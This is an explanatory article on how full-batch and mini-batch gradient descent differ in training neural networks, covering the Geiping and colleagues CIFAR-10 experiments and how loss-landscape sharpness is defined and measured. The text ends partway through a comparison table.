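# Sharpness of the loss landscape under full-batch gradient descent

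## Gradient descent with and without random sampling

Gradient descent is the standard family of methods for training neural networks. A network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them step by step until its outputs fit a set of examples. Full-batch gradient descent (GD) uses all of the examples at every step. Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is used in nearly all practical work, uses a small random sample of them at each step.

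Gradient descent with random sampling and gradient descent without it both reduce the training loss, but they can stop at quite different solutions. Researchers call a solution flat when a small change in the weights barely changes the loss, and sharp when the loss rises steeply around it. Flat solutions are thought to work better on new data, and random sampling is thought to lead to them, though either belief may be wrong.

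### The training loss and the update rule

Take a network that sorts images into ten classes, and a training set of N images with their correct labels. For image number i, a loss function ℓᵢ(w) turns the network's answer into a number that is small when the answer is good. The usual choice for classification is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of about 2.3 on every image. One that gives 99% to the correct class has a loss of about 0.01. The training loss is the average over the training set:

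L(w) = (1/N) · [ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓ_N(w)]

Here w stands for all the weights together, a single point in a space with one dimension per weight.

The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a step the opposite way should lower it. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares the procedure to finding low ground in the dark with a ball: let it roll a little, stop it, let it roll a little again. As a formula, one step of full-batch GD is

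wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η ∇L(wₖ)

where k counts the steps and η is the learning rate, the number that sets how far the weights move for a given slope.

If the learning rate η is small enough, each step lowers the loss by roughly η times the squared length of the gradient. This estimate ignores changes in the slope along the step, and the resulting error grows with the square of η. If η is too large, a step can therefore carry the weights across a valley and up the other side.

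Practitioners rarely keep η fixed. A learning-rate schedule usually raises it from zero at the start (the warm-up) and lowers it again later.

### What sampling adds

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the full gradient needs one calculation for every training image. Grosse, in *Taylor Approximations*, his course notes, calls this prohibitive in practice. SGD makes do with an estimate. It draws a mini-batch B, perhaps 128 images, and uses the gradient of the average loss over those images alone:

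wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η ∇L_B(wₖ)

Most software shuffles the training set, splits it into mini-batches, uses each mini-batch once, and then shuffles again.

Adding and subtracting the full gradient gives the form in which theorists usually study SGD:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η ∇L(wₖ) + η gₖ, with gₖ = ∇L(wₖ) − ∇L_B(wₖ)

The extra term gₖ is the gradient noise. Suppose a model has one weight and four training examples, whose gradients at the current weight are 4, 2, −1 and 3. The full gradient is their mean, 2. A mini-batch of the first two examples gives a gradient of 3, so the noise is −1 and the step is 1.5 times as long as the full-batch step. A mini-batch of the other two gives 1, so the noise is +1 and the step is half as long as the full-batch step. The noise averages to zero over all possible draws.

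The variance of mini-batch noise falls in inverse proportion to the batch size, so a batch four times as large roughly halves the typical error. At full batch the noise is zero apart from rounding error. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), checked how much rounding matters. On an untrained network, the gradients of two random mini-batches of 128 images differed by about 5%, while two computations of the same full gradient differed by about three parts in ten million.

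The noise from random sampling arises because gradients differ between training examples, so it is strong in directions where they differ a lot and weak where they are similar. This pattern changes as the weights change. Adding equally strong noise to the weights in every direction is therefore a poor approximation.

### Steps and epochs

A step is one update of the weights, and an epoch is one pass through the training set. In full-batch training each epoch has exactly one step, so the two units are easy to confuse.

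The dataset Geiping and colleagues used in their experiment, CIFAR-10, shows how much the number of steps can differ between SGD and full-batch GD. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, lists 50,000 training images. At a batch size of 128, these make 390 mini-batches, with 80 images left over. SGD therefore takes 390 steps per epoch, or 117,000 steps in 300 epochs. Full-batch GD takes one step per epoch, or 300 steps in 300 epochs.

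| | Mini-batch SGD, batch size 128 | Full-batch GD |
|---|---|---|
| Images per step | 128 | 50,000 |
| Steps per epoch | 390 | 1 |
| Steps in 300 epochs | 117,000 | 300 |
| Images processed in 300 epochs | about 15 million | 15 million |

Both columns require about the same amount of computation, but SGD updates the weights 390 times as often. Switching from mini-batches to the full batch while keeping the number of epochs fixed therefore removes more than 99% of the updates as well as the gradient noise, and either change could explain a worse result.

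### The rest of the training recipe

The purpose of lowering the training loss is generalisation, which is good performance on data not used in training. A network can instead overfit, reaching a low training loss by fitting accidental patterns. In Hanada's example, a network trained on photographs of huskies with snow in the background may learn the rule that snow means dog. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lan, Schäfer and Liu, 2025) defines the generalisation gap as the difference between the training loss and the loss over the whole population from which the data came.

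Researchers usually measure generalisation by validation accuracy, the share of held-out images that the network classifies correctly. Strictly, a validation set is for choosing settings and a separate test set is for the final score. Geiping and colleagues train on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so their validation images are the dataset's 10,000 test images. If researchers also choose their settings by accuracy on those images, the reported accuracy will be slightly too high.

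Four more ingredients belong to a modern training recipe, and all four appear in the SGD baseline of Geiping and colleagues.

Momentum adds part of the previous update to the next one. With their momentum of 0.9, each update is 0.9 times the last update plus the new gradient step. If the gradient stays constant, the updates grow to ten times the length of a step without momentum. If the gradient keeps changing sign, successive contributions largely cancel. They use the Nesterov variant, which computes the gradient at the position momentum is already carrying the weights toward (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026).

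Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which discourages large weights. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a multiple of the squared length of w to the loss. The baseline uses a weight decay of 0.0005, which at a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks every weight by 0.005% per step.

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network to a standard mean and spread, computed over a block of images. During training, the network's output for one image therefore depends a little on which other images are in its block, so random mini-batches affect training through batch normalisation as well as through gradient noise. In their full-batch runs, Geiping and colleagues avoid this effect by normalising over blocks of 128 images and keeping the same images in each block throughout.

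Data augmentation enlarges the training set with altered copies. Here the program flips images left to right at random, and pads each one by four pixels before cutting out a random 32-by-32 square. Training is therefore random even at full batch, because the images change from epoch to epoch. A strict test of training without randomness has to drop the augmentation or fix all the altered copies in advance.

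The baseline schedule raises the learning rate from 0 to 0.1 over the first five epochs, then lowers it along a cosine curve to 0 by epoch 300. Practitioners arrived at values like these over years of work with small batches, and the same values may not suit 300 full-batch steps.

### Curvature and the Hessian

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at a point. Second derivatives describe how quickly that slope changes, and sharpness is based on them.

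For a single weight w with loss L(w) = ½aw², the slope is aw and the second derivative, which measures curvature, is a everywhere. A negative second derivative would mean that the curve bends downward, as at the top of a hill. For any positive a, the minimum is at w = 0, where the loss is zero. Moving the weight 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 if a = 1 and by 0.5 if a = 100, because the curvature is a hundred times greater.

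With many weights there is a second derivative for every pair of them: how the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. The table of all these numbers is the Hessian, H. For a small move d away from a point where the gradient is zero, the loss changes by approximately

½ dᵀH d

which is the many-dimensional version of ½aw². Along any direction v of length one, vᵀHv is the second derivative of the loss on the line through that point in direction v.

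The curvature usually differs from one direction to another. For example, the loss ½(100x² + y²), with two weights x and y, forms a long narrow valley. Its Hessian has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The curvature is 100 along x, 1 along y, and 50.5, the average, at 45 degrees between them. No direction has a curvature above 100 or below 1. These two extremes are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and its eigenvectors point along the x and y axes.

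The same holds for any Hessian, except that the special directions are usually mixtures of many weights. There is always a set of perpendicular directions along which the matrix simply multiplies vectors by a number. These numbers are the eigenvalues, and each is the curvature along its direction. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest upward curvature in any direction. Sharpness means this eigenvalue unless another measure is named.

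A point where the gradient is zero is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, because every small move increases the loss. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Grosse describes the typical eigenvalues of a neural network during training as a few large positive ones, some small ones of either sign, and a great many zeros. The zeros arise because the network has surplus weights, so many combined changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. "Flat" and "sharp" are therefore imprecise terms, since even a sharp solution is flat in most directions, and a few directions of high curvature can make the top eigenvalue very large.

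The full Hessian is too large to write out for a network of ordinary size. ResNet-18, the 18-layer image classifier that Geiping and colleagues train, has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has more than a hundred trillion entries. But multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary gradient, and such products are enough to estimate the top eigenvalue.

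### The question in dispute

The common view is that noise from random sampling leads SGD to flat minima by knocking the weights out of narrow valleys and leaving them in wide ones. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, linked large batches to sharp solutions and poorer generalisation. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) summarises later work in which SGD's pull toward flat minima strengthens as mini-batches get smaller. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) includes a full-batch control run that neither reached flat minima nor generalised. The paper takes this as a sign that noise is necessary in the networks it studied, but grants that its experiments do not establish whether flatness causes the better generalisation.

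Noise might help for a reason other than flatness. Lan and colleagues built a toy problem with two weights by averaging 30 functions drawn with replacement from a pool of 30, which mimics the chance involved in collecting a training set. The resulting training loss had a spurious minimum that was deeper and wider than the one that suited the whole pool, but SGD still settled in the latter. Over 100 starting points, SGD had an average test loss of 5.33, while plain GD and GD with random noise unrelated to the data both had losses of about 11 or higher. In this problem, SGD's noise steered it away from places where the sampled functions differed.

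Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) solve a simplified network exactly in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* They find that SGD in this network favors solutions where the gradient fluctuates little between mini-batches and has no built-in preference for flatness. These solutions are the flattest when label errors in the training data are equally strong across all outputs, but when the errors are uneven, SGD can settle on a solution much sharper than others with the same training loss.

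There are reasons to think that randomness is dispensable. Finite steps make GD behave differently from continuous descent, and *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) analyses a rule for choosing step sizes that, under certain assumptions, moves the weights toward regions with a smaller top eigenvalue without any noise. Geiping and colleagues start from a related hypothesis about ordinary image classifiers, that gradient noise is an intermediate factor whose useful effects can be reproduced with settings chosen for full-batch training and an explicit term in the loss.

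So does sampling noise lead training to flat solutions that generalise well, or can a deterministic method reach them too?

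## What happens when full-batch training keeps the settings made for SGD

The simplest way to test whether training needs sampling noise is to take a recipe that works with mini-batches and remove only the sampling. Geiping and colleagues began with this test, which they ran as the default run. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the baseline's settings (Nesterov momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005, and a peak learning rate of 0.1 with warm-up and cosine decay) but used the whole training set for every update, which left 300 steps. They kept the random flips and crops and applied batch normalisation over fixed blocks of 128 images.

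Full-batch training with the SGD settings reached a validation accuracy of 75.42%, against 95.70% for SGD. Its training loss was 0.521, against 0.0017. These are averages over about five runs, and the accuracies varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A training loss of 0.521 means that the network typically gave the correct class a probability of about 59%, compared with 99.8% for SGD.

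### The same settings over fewer steps

The same settings have different effects in the two runs. Five epochs of warm-up take 1,950 steps for SGD and five steps for the default run. The learning rate summed over all steps is about 5,850 for SGD and about 15 for the default run, and momentum of 0.9 multiplies both sums by roughly ten.

Because of the smaller sum, the default run has time to descend in the steep directions but not in the gently curved ones. If the loss along a direction is a parabola with a curvature of 0.01, small steps shrink the distance to the bottom exponentially, and the default run leaves about exp(−0.01 × 150), or roughly a fifth, of the original distance. The same calculation for SGD, leaving out its noise, gives exp(−585), which is effectively zero. In a direction with a curvature of 1, 300 steps are enough. Weight decay also loses most of its effect. Acting alone,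 it would shrink a weight by about 7% over the default run and to almost nothing over the SGD run.

Practitioners often raise the learning rate along with the batch size to make up for taking fewer steps. Geiping and colleagues note that for the full dataset, a linear scaling rule would give a rate of 39 and a square-root rule would give 1.975, but the default run keeps the rate at 0.1.

However, a learning rate of 39 is hardly realistic. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a wider residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at many batch sizes and tuned the learning rate for each. Without momentum, the best rate grew in proportion to the batch size up to about 512 images and then stayed constant, as they had predicted from the way curvature limits the size of stable steps. Beyond that batch size, test accuracy fell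 and the final training loss rose. Full-batch training takes 390 times fewer steps, and a larger learning rate cannot make up for that.

### Results on other networks

Geiping and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more image classifiers without changing any of these settings. The table gives validation accuracy in percent, with the spread between runs.

| Network | Mini-batch SGD | Default settings, full batch | Difference in points |
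|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.70 ± 0.11 | 75.42 ± 0.13 | 20.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.65 ± 0.18 | 55.03 ± 3.89 | 40.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 95.80 ± 0.15 | 77.26 ± 0.28 | 18.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.80 ± 0.25 | 77.26 ± 0.28 | 18.5 |
| VGG-16 | 94.42 ± 0.89 | 46.95 ± 19.51 | 47.5 |

Every network loses a lot of accuracy, but the drop varies too much to treat ResNet-18's 20 points as the general effect of full-batch training. The five networks are within 1.4 points of each other under SGD but span 30 points under full-batch GD. VGG-16's spread of 19.51 means that its runs reached very different accuracies, and some may hardly have trained. The entries for ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 are identical to the last digit, including the spread, so one may be a copying error.

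### Poor fit and poor generalisation

Low validation accuracy can come from overfitting or from failing to fit the training images. The default run failed to fit them, so its results do not show whether it would also have generalised badly after fitting them.

The default run therefore does not end at a "sharp minimum", or at a minimum of any kind. The weights stopped moving because the schedule took the learning rate to zero at step 300, when the training loss was still about 300 times as high as SGD's. Full-batch runs of 3,000 steps on the same network reach a far lower loss, so there is little reason to think that this run was stuck in a poor local minimum. Away from a minimum the loss also has a slope, so curvature alone does not describe how it changes around the weights.

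Geiping and colleagues call the default model sharp and say it neither trains nor generalises well. They judge sharpness from plots of the loss along a random direction and report no Hessian eigenvalues for any model. The learning rate also follows a schedule, so the run has no single stability threshold to compare a measured sharpness with.

The difference between poor fit and poor generalisation matters just as much for the full-batch control run that *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* uses in its argument for noise. After 80 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, that run reached 36.7% accuracy on its training images and 32.71% on test images. SGD at a batch size of 32 reached 85.52% on test images, but all the SGD runs reached 100% training accuracy, with ten times as many images and many thousands of steps at higher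 learning rates. The gap between training and test accuracy was about 4 points for the full-batch run, against 14 or more for SGD. The full-batch gap was smaller because the run had learned so little, and the run provides almost no evidence about noise.

### Putting noise back

If the default run failed because it lacked noise, adding noise might fix it. Geiping and colleagues tried two simple forms of noise at full batch, each at a strength of 0.01. Validation accuracy was 75.42% without added noise. It fell to 61.41% with additive noise, which does not depend on the size of the gradient, and rose to 79.25% with multiplicative noise, which scales with the gradient.

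So simple noise does not fix the default run, but this is weak evidence against noise in general. Each form was tested at only one strength, neither varies between directions the way mini-batch noise does, and neither adds training steps.

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, imitated the noise of small-batch training more closely. They multiplied each training example's gradient by its own random factor, which gives large-batch updates the same variation in every direction as small-batch updates. This worked about as well as raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, which closed part of the gap between large-batch and small-batch training. They found no such benefit from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, or from adding errors to the labels. The pattern of the noise therefore seems to matter, at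 least for batches of a few thousand images.

Geiping and colleagues also ran SGD with mini-batches drawn once and reused in the same order every epoch. Accuracy fell by only 0.45 points, to 95.25%. They attributed the drop to batch normalisation, which benefits from fresh blocks of images. When they replaced it with group normalisation, which handles each image separately, accuracy was 94.44% without reshuffling and 94.55% with it, a difference well within the spread between runs.

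Fresh random draws therefore contribute very little here. Like ordinary SGD, these runs still take 117,000 steps, and each mini-batch gradient still differs from the full gradient. The runs cannot show which of these two features matters.

### Too few steps

The default full-batch run takes fewer steps in total than SGD takes in its first epoch. An obvious alternative explanation is therefore that full-batch GD could fail from undertraining rather than from a lack of noise. Researchers had already raised this possibility for batches of moderate size.

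Hoffer and colleagues compared batches of 128 and 4,096 images. With the number of epochs held equal, a 44-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 reached 92.83% accuracy with the small batch and 86.10% with the large one. Raising the learning rate increased the large-batch accuracy to 89.30%, and also computing batch normalisation over blocks of 128 images increased it to 90.50%. When they then stretched the schedule by a factor of 32, so that both batch sizes had the same number of steps, the large batch reached 93.07%. Across six combinations of network and dataset, the large batch with all these changes ended above the small one in five and 0.13 points below it in the sixth.

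One objection is that Keskar and colleagues found large batches did worse even when training went on until the loss stopped improving, which does not look like a shortage of steps. Hoffer and colleagues answer that such a stopping rule can mislead. In their runs, more steps at the initial high learning rate improved the final accuracy even while the validation error showed no visible change.

Hoffer and colleagues based their explanation on the distance between the weights and their starting point, which grew with the logarithm of the number of steps. If wide minima matter and lie farther from the start, reaching them takes very many steps, so a short run could end somewhere sharp before it gets to one. The argument is informal and treats training as a random walk, so it does not carry over directly to full-batch GD. Their batches of 4,096 images still had gradient noise, and they raised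 the learning rate to preserve the noise in the updates.

Recent work on other models also finds that the number of steps confounds comparisons of batch size. *Exploring Landscapes for Better Minima along Valleys* (2025) describes six runs on a small regression task with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Training needed 20 epochs or fewer with batches of 256 and about 2,000 epochs with batches of 32,768, but the number of steps was similar. With the large batches, the loss stayed level for a long time and then dropped suddenly, so training for a normal number of epochs would have ended before the drop.

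*Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) compares SGD with Adam on language models, fixing either the amount of text or the number of steps. SGD falls further behind Adam as the batch grows, but it improves greatly with more steps and can catch up if training is long enough. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) cites an analysis of a simple noisy quadratic loss, in which early progress under SGD depends mainly on the number of steps rather than the batch size. If that holds for image classifiers, 300 full-batch steps should make about as much progress as 300 mini-batch steps at the same learning rates.

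Fixing the number of steps also favours large batches, because they process more data. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) studies a method that adapts language models by training a small set of added weights. When every run had 200 steps, larger batches did better, though the advantage levelled off at large sizes. The paper concludes that too few updates explain some, but not all, of the damage seen with large batches when the amount of data is fixed.

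None of these studies repeats the default run. The cleanest check would be to run it for 117,000 full-batch steps, which would process 5.85 billion images, compared with 15 million for SGD.

### Better results within 300 steps

The shortage of steps does not explain the whole 20-point deficit either, because Geiping and colleagues recovered about half of it without adding steps. Clipping, which limits the length of the full gradient, brought accuracy to 84.40% in a 300-step run. With clipping and a gradient penalty computed on blocks of 32 images, accuracy reached 86.28%.

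| Full-batch run, 300 steps | Validation accuracy | Points below SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 75.42% | 20.3 |
| With clipping | 84.40% | 11.3 |
| With clipping and gradient penalty | 86.28% | 9.4 |

The 84.40% comes from a single run and the 86.28% from two. Some of the improvement could also come from a higher learning rate rather than from clipping and the penalty. Geiping and colleagues do not restate the learning-rate schedule for these short runs, but in their main experiments with clipping, the rate warms up over 400 steps to a peak of 0.4 or 0.8. On that schedule, a 300-step run would end during warm-up at a rate of 0.3 or 0.6, several times the peak of the default run. If they shortened the schedule instead, the peak may still have been higher than 0.1.

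The default settings were therefore a poor choice even for 300 steps. This fits Geiping and colleagues' suggestion that full-batch training looks difficult partly because researchers have spent much more effort tuning small-batch training. The remaining 9.4-point gap can't be attributed to undertraining alone, because these runs also lack noise and nobody has shown that 86.28% is the best result possible in 300 steps.

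### When large batches fit better and still generalise worse

Smith and colleagues point out that comparing batch sizes at equal epochs cannot isolate generalisation, because very large batches then also do worse on the training data. They therefore trained every batch size for the same 9,765 steps, again tuning the learning rate for each.

| Batch size | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
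| 256 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 2,048 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 8,192 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

Increasing the batch size up to 2,048 images improves both the fit to the training data and the accuracy on test images. At a batch size of 32,768, the network fits the training data better than at 2,048, but its test accuracy is five points lower. Undertraining cannot easily explain this drop. Training for too long does not explain it either, because shorter runs at a batch size of 16,384 did no better.

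Smith and colleagues conclude that gradient noise can improve generalisation, though they limit the claim to the architectures and learning-rate schedule they used. Their result is the strongest evidence here that very large batches have a problem beyond slow fitting. Their largest batch is about two thirds of CIFAR-10, so it still has some sampling noise. The five points are a quarter the size of the default run's deficit, but the networks and schedules differ too much to subtract one figure from the other.

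## How sharpness is defined and measured

To compare the flatness of solutions reached by different training methods, researchers have to reduce the shape of the loss around the final weights to a single number. The three common choices are the largest curvature in any direction, the average curvature, and the largest loss increase within a small distance. Which of two networks is flatter can depend on the measure used, and all three measures can change even when a change in the weights leaves the network's outputs exactly the same.

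### Steepest and average curvature

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λ₁, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most. The average curvature is the trace of the Hessian divided by the number of weights, n. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so the average curvature is the mean eigenvalue.

The mean eigenvalue of the Hessian H, which is the trace divided by n, is the expected curvature in a random direction. A random unit vector v has, on average, 1/n of its squared length along each eigenvector, so the expected value of vᵀHv is (λ₁ + … + λₙ)/n. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2023) describes the largest eigenvalue as a measure of the worst-case loss increase and the trace as a measure of the expected increase under random changes to the weights.

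In a large network, sharpness and average curvature can differ greatly. For example, two networks could have 11 million weights each. Network A has ten eigenvalues of 100 and zeros elsewhere, so its sharpness is 100 and its average curvature is about 0.00009. Network B has 11 million eigenvalues of 0.001, so its sharpness and average curvature are both 0.001. Network A is 100,000 times sharper than B by the largest eigenvalue, but 11 times flatter by average curvature. Trained networks look more like A. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their large-batch solutions rose steeply only within a small subspace, with perhaps 5% of the dimensions.

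### The largest loss increase nearby

The ball measure avoids second derivatives. It is the largest increase in the loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

max L(w + d) − L(w), over all moves d of length at most ρ

At a minimum with a quadratic loss, this can be worked out exactly. The increase is ½ dᵀH d. If cᵢ is the length of d along eigenvector i, the increase equals ½(λ₁c₁² + … + λₙcₙ²), and the squares of the cᵢ can add up to at most ρ². The sum is largest when the whole move goes along the steepest eigenvector, which gives

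largest increase = ½ρ²λ₁

If the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum is 100, the loss can rise by up to 0.125 within a ball of radius 0.05. The ball measure and the largest eigenvalue therefore give the same information at such a minimum.

Away from a minimum, the loss also has a slope, so its largest increase within a ball of radius ρ depends on the gradient as well as on the largest eigenvalue λ₁. Kaur and colleagues show that, for a quadratic loss, this increase is at most ρ times the length of the gradient plus ½ρ²λ₁. If the gradient has length 1, the radius is 0.05 and the largest eigenvalue is 10, the slope contributes up to 0.05 and the curvature up to 0.0125. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) points out that, for a small enough radius, the ball measure mostly measures the gradient. This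 would apply to the default run, which stopped well short of a minimum. The average increase over random moves does not have this problem, because the slope's effects on uphill and downhill moves cancel.

Keskar and colleagues searched a box rather than a ball, letting each weight wᵢ move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1), so large weights could move further. They divided the largest loss increase by one plus the original loss and multiplied by 100. For their deeper CIFAR-10 network and ε = 0.001, the result was 8.7 for small-batch solutions and 925 for large-batch ones. When they restricted the search to a random 100-dimensional subspace, the values were 0.95 and 25.

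These figures are only a rough guide to the largest eigenvalue. The search for the highest loss ran for just ten iterations, so it may have missed the true maximum. For a quadratic loss at an exact minimum, halving ε would make the value four times smaller, but across the six networks and two batch sizes, the full-space values fell by factors between 1.5 and 5.3.

### Training against the ball measure

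Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that tries to keep the ball measure small. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) set out to minimise the highest loss within the ball, plus a weight-decay term, instead of the loss at w alone.

Finding the highest point exactly at every step would cost too much, so SAM approximates it. It moves a distance ρ straight uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

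wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η ∇L(wₖ + ρ ∇L(wₖ)/‖∇L(wₖ)‖)

Each step needs two gradient calculations instead of one. The exact derivative also includes terms involving the Hessian, but Foret and colleagues drop them for speed. In a first experiment, including these terms made the results worse.

Because of these shortcuts, it is not obvious which kind of sharpness SAM reduces. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, worked this out for small radii and learning rates, assuming that the minima form a connected surface. Full-batch SAM moves along this surface toward minima with lower worst-case curvature (the largest Hessian eigenvalue), because its updates gradually align the gradient with the corresponding eigenvector. With one example per step, SAM instead moves toward minima with lower average curvature (measured by the Hessian's trace).

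### Two minima with the same function

A model with two weights shows how sharpness can change while the function stays the same. The model multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so its output is abx. With a single training example, x = 1 with target 1, and half the squared error as the loss,

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, so the minima form a curve. On that curve the Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two positions. Its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero, and its eigenvector points along the curve, where the loss is flat. The other eigenvalue therefore equals the trace, a² + b².

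The sharpness is 2 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Raising b by 0.1 from (1, 1) increases the product ab to 1.1 and the loss to 0.005, while the same change from (10, 0.1) increases ab to 2 and the loss to 0.5. Before this change, both models return their input unchanged, so they make identical predictions on any data and generalise equally well.

### The rescaling argument

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that ordinary networks have the same property. Many networks use the rectifier, or ReLU, which passes positive inputs through and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number α therefore multiplies its output by α. As a result, multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

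The Hessian does change, because second derivatives within the first of these layers shrink by a factor of α² while those within the second grow by α². Dinh and colleagues show that a very large or very small α can make the largest eigenvalue and the trace arbitrarily large at any minimum with a non-zero Hessian. In deeper networks, rescaling can often do this to many eigenvalues at once, so counting the steep directions does not solve the problem either.

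The ball measure fails in a similar way. Rescaling can shrink a layer's weights until the ball of radius ρ includes the point where they are all zero. At that point the network's output does not depend on its input, so the measure is high however good the original network was. In the two-weight model, a ball of radius 0.1 around (0.1, 10) includes (0, 10), where the output is always zero and the loss is 0.5. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar failure for the random-subspace version that Keskar and colleagues used.

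The argument proves that a sharp minimum can generalise as well as a flat one, but not that training ends at such minima. Kaur and colleagues call the rescaled networks artificial and unlikely to be reached by SGD. Rescaling a ReLU network also produces high sharpness more easily than low sharpness. In the two-weight model, it can raise the sharpness without limit but can never bring it below 2.

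### Weight scale under batch normalisation

Batch normalisation removes even that lower limit. It resets every signal to a standard spread, so multiplying all the weights of the preceding layer by α, without adjusting any other layer, leaves the output the same except for a slight change caused by the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If L(αw) = L(w) for every positive α, where w is a layer's weights, a change of a given length in w has less effect on the loss when the weights are larger. The gradient at αw is 1/α times the gradient at w, and the curvature is 1/α² times as large, so halving the weights quadruples the curvature within that layer. Dinh and colleagues similarly prove that under weight normalisation, a related technique, every minimum has equivalents that are as sharp or as flat as one likes.

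This matters for comparing the default run with the SGD run, because both use batch normalisation. Weight decay has far more time to shrink the weights in the SGD run, but training can also make them grow. The size of the weights could therefore explain part of any difference in raw curvature between the two final networks, and it could make either one appear sharper.

### Measures that do not change under rescaling

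One reply is to measure each change relative to the size of the weight. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines adaptive sharpness as the largest loss increase when each weight wᵢ moves by |wᵢ|uᵢ and the vector u has length at most ρ. In the two-weight model, a becomes a(1 + u₁) and b becomes b(1 + u₂). Their product is (1 + u₁)(1 + u₂) at every minimum with positive weights, so adaptive sharpness is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The box used by Keskar and colleagues also widens with the size of each weight, but the 1 added to its width keeps it from cancelling the rescaling completely.

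Adaptive sharpness fixes both problems described above, which come from rescaling between ReLU layers and from the scale of weights before batch normalisation. But it still depends on the scale of the final classifier. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its output scores by a large number pushes both the cross-entropy loss and the adaptive sharpness toward zero without changing the predicted classes. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also compute sharpness after rescaling each image's scores to a standard spread.

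Relative flatness takes another route, by weighting the curvature of a single layer by the size of its weights. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, define it as

κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · Tr(Hₛₜ), summed over all pairs of rows s and t

where wₛ is the row of weights leading to output s of the layer, ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ is the inner product of two rows, and Hₛₜ holds the second derivatives between them. For a layer with one output, this is the squared length of the weights times the trace. In the two-weight model, the layer with weight b has curvature a², so its relative flatness is b²a² = 1 at every minimum. Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper solution.

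Rescaling whole layers leaves relative flatness unchanged, but rescaling individual neurons that feed into the chosen layer can alter it unless researchers first standardise those neurons by their variance over the training set. Petzka and colleagues prove a link to generalisation, but their proof requires a local minimum, representative training data, and labels that stay the same close to each training example. The measure excludes curvature in the other layers.

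An approximate measure of flatness can change even when the model's predictions do not. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines an upper bound that researchers use in place of exact relative flatness for the last layer. Adding the same vector to every class's row of weights shifts all the scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Exact relative flatness also stays the same, but the bound can grow without limit. Subtracting the average row from every row before computing the bound fixes this.

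A more general proposal is to remove the symmetries before measuring sharpness. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues that flatness is a property of the function only after this step, since some flat directions exist only because different weights compute the same function. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) treats all weight settings connected by such a symmetry as one point and takes the trace of the Hessian in the resulting space. In the two-weight model, the only remaining variable is p = ab, and the loss ½(p − 1)² has a curvature of 1.

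That number still depends on how one measures distance in the reduced space. The curvature would be ¼ if the variable were 2ab. Miyagawa's theorems also assume a squared-error loss and an exact fit to the training data, so they do not cover the cross-entropy classifiers discussed here. His numerical tests use small networks trained on 25 examples. Other architectures may need more than a correction for rescaling. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work that found a richer set of symmetries in transformers, the networks behind most language models.

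The table compares the measures at the two minima.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
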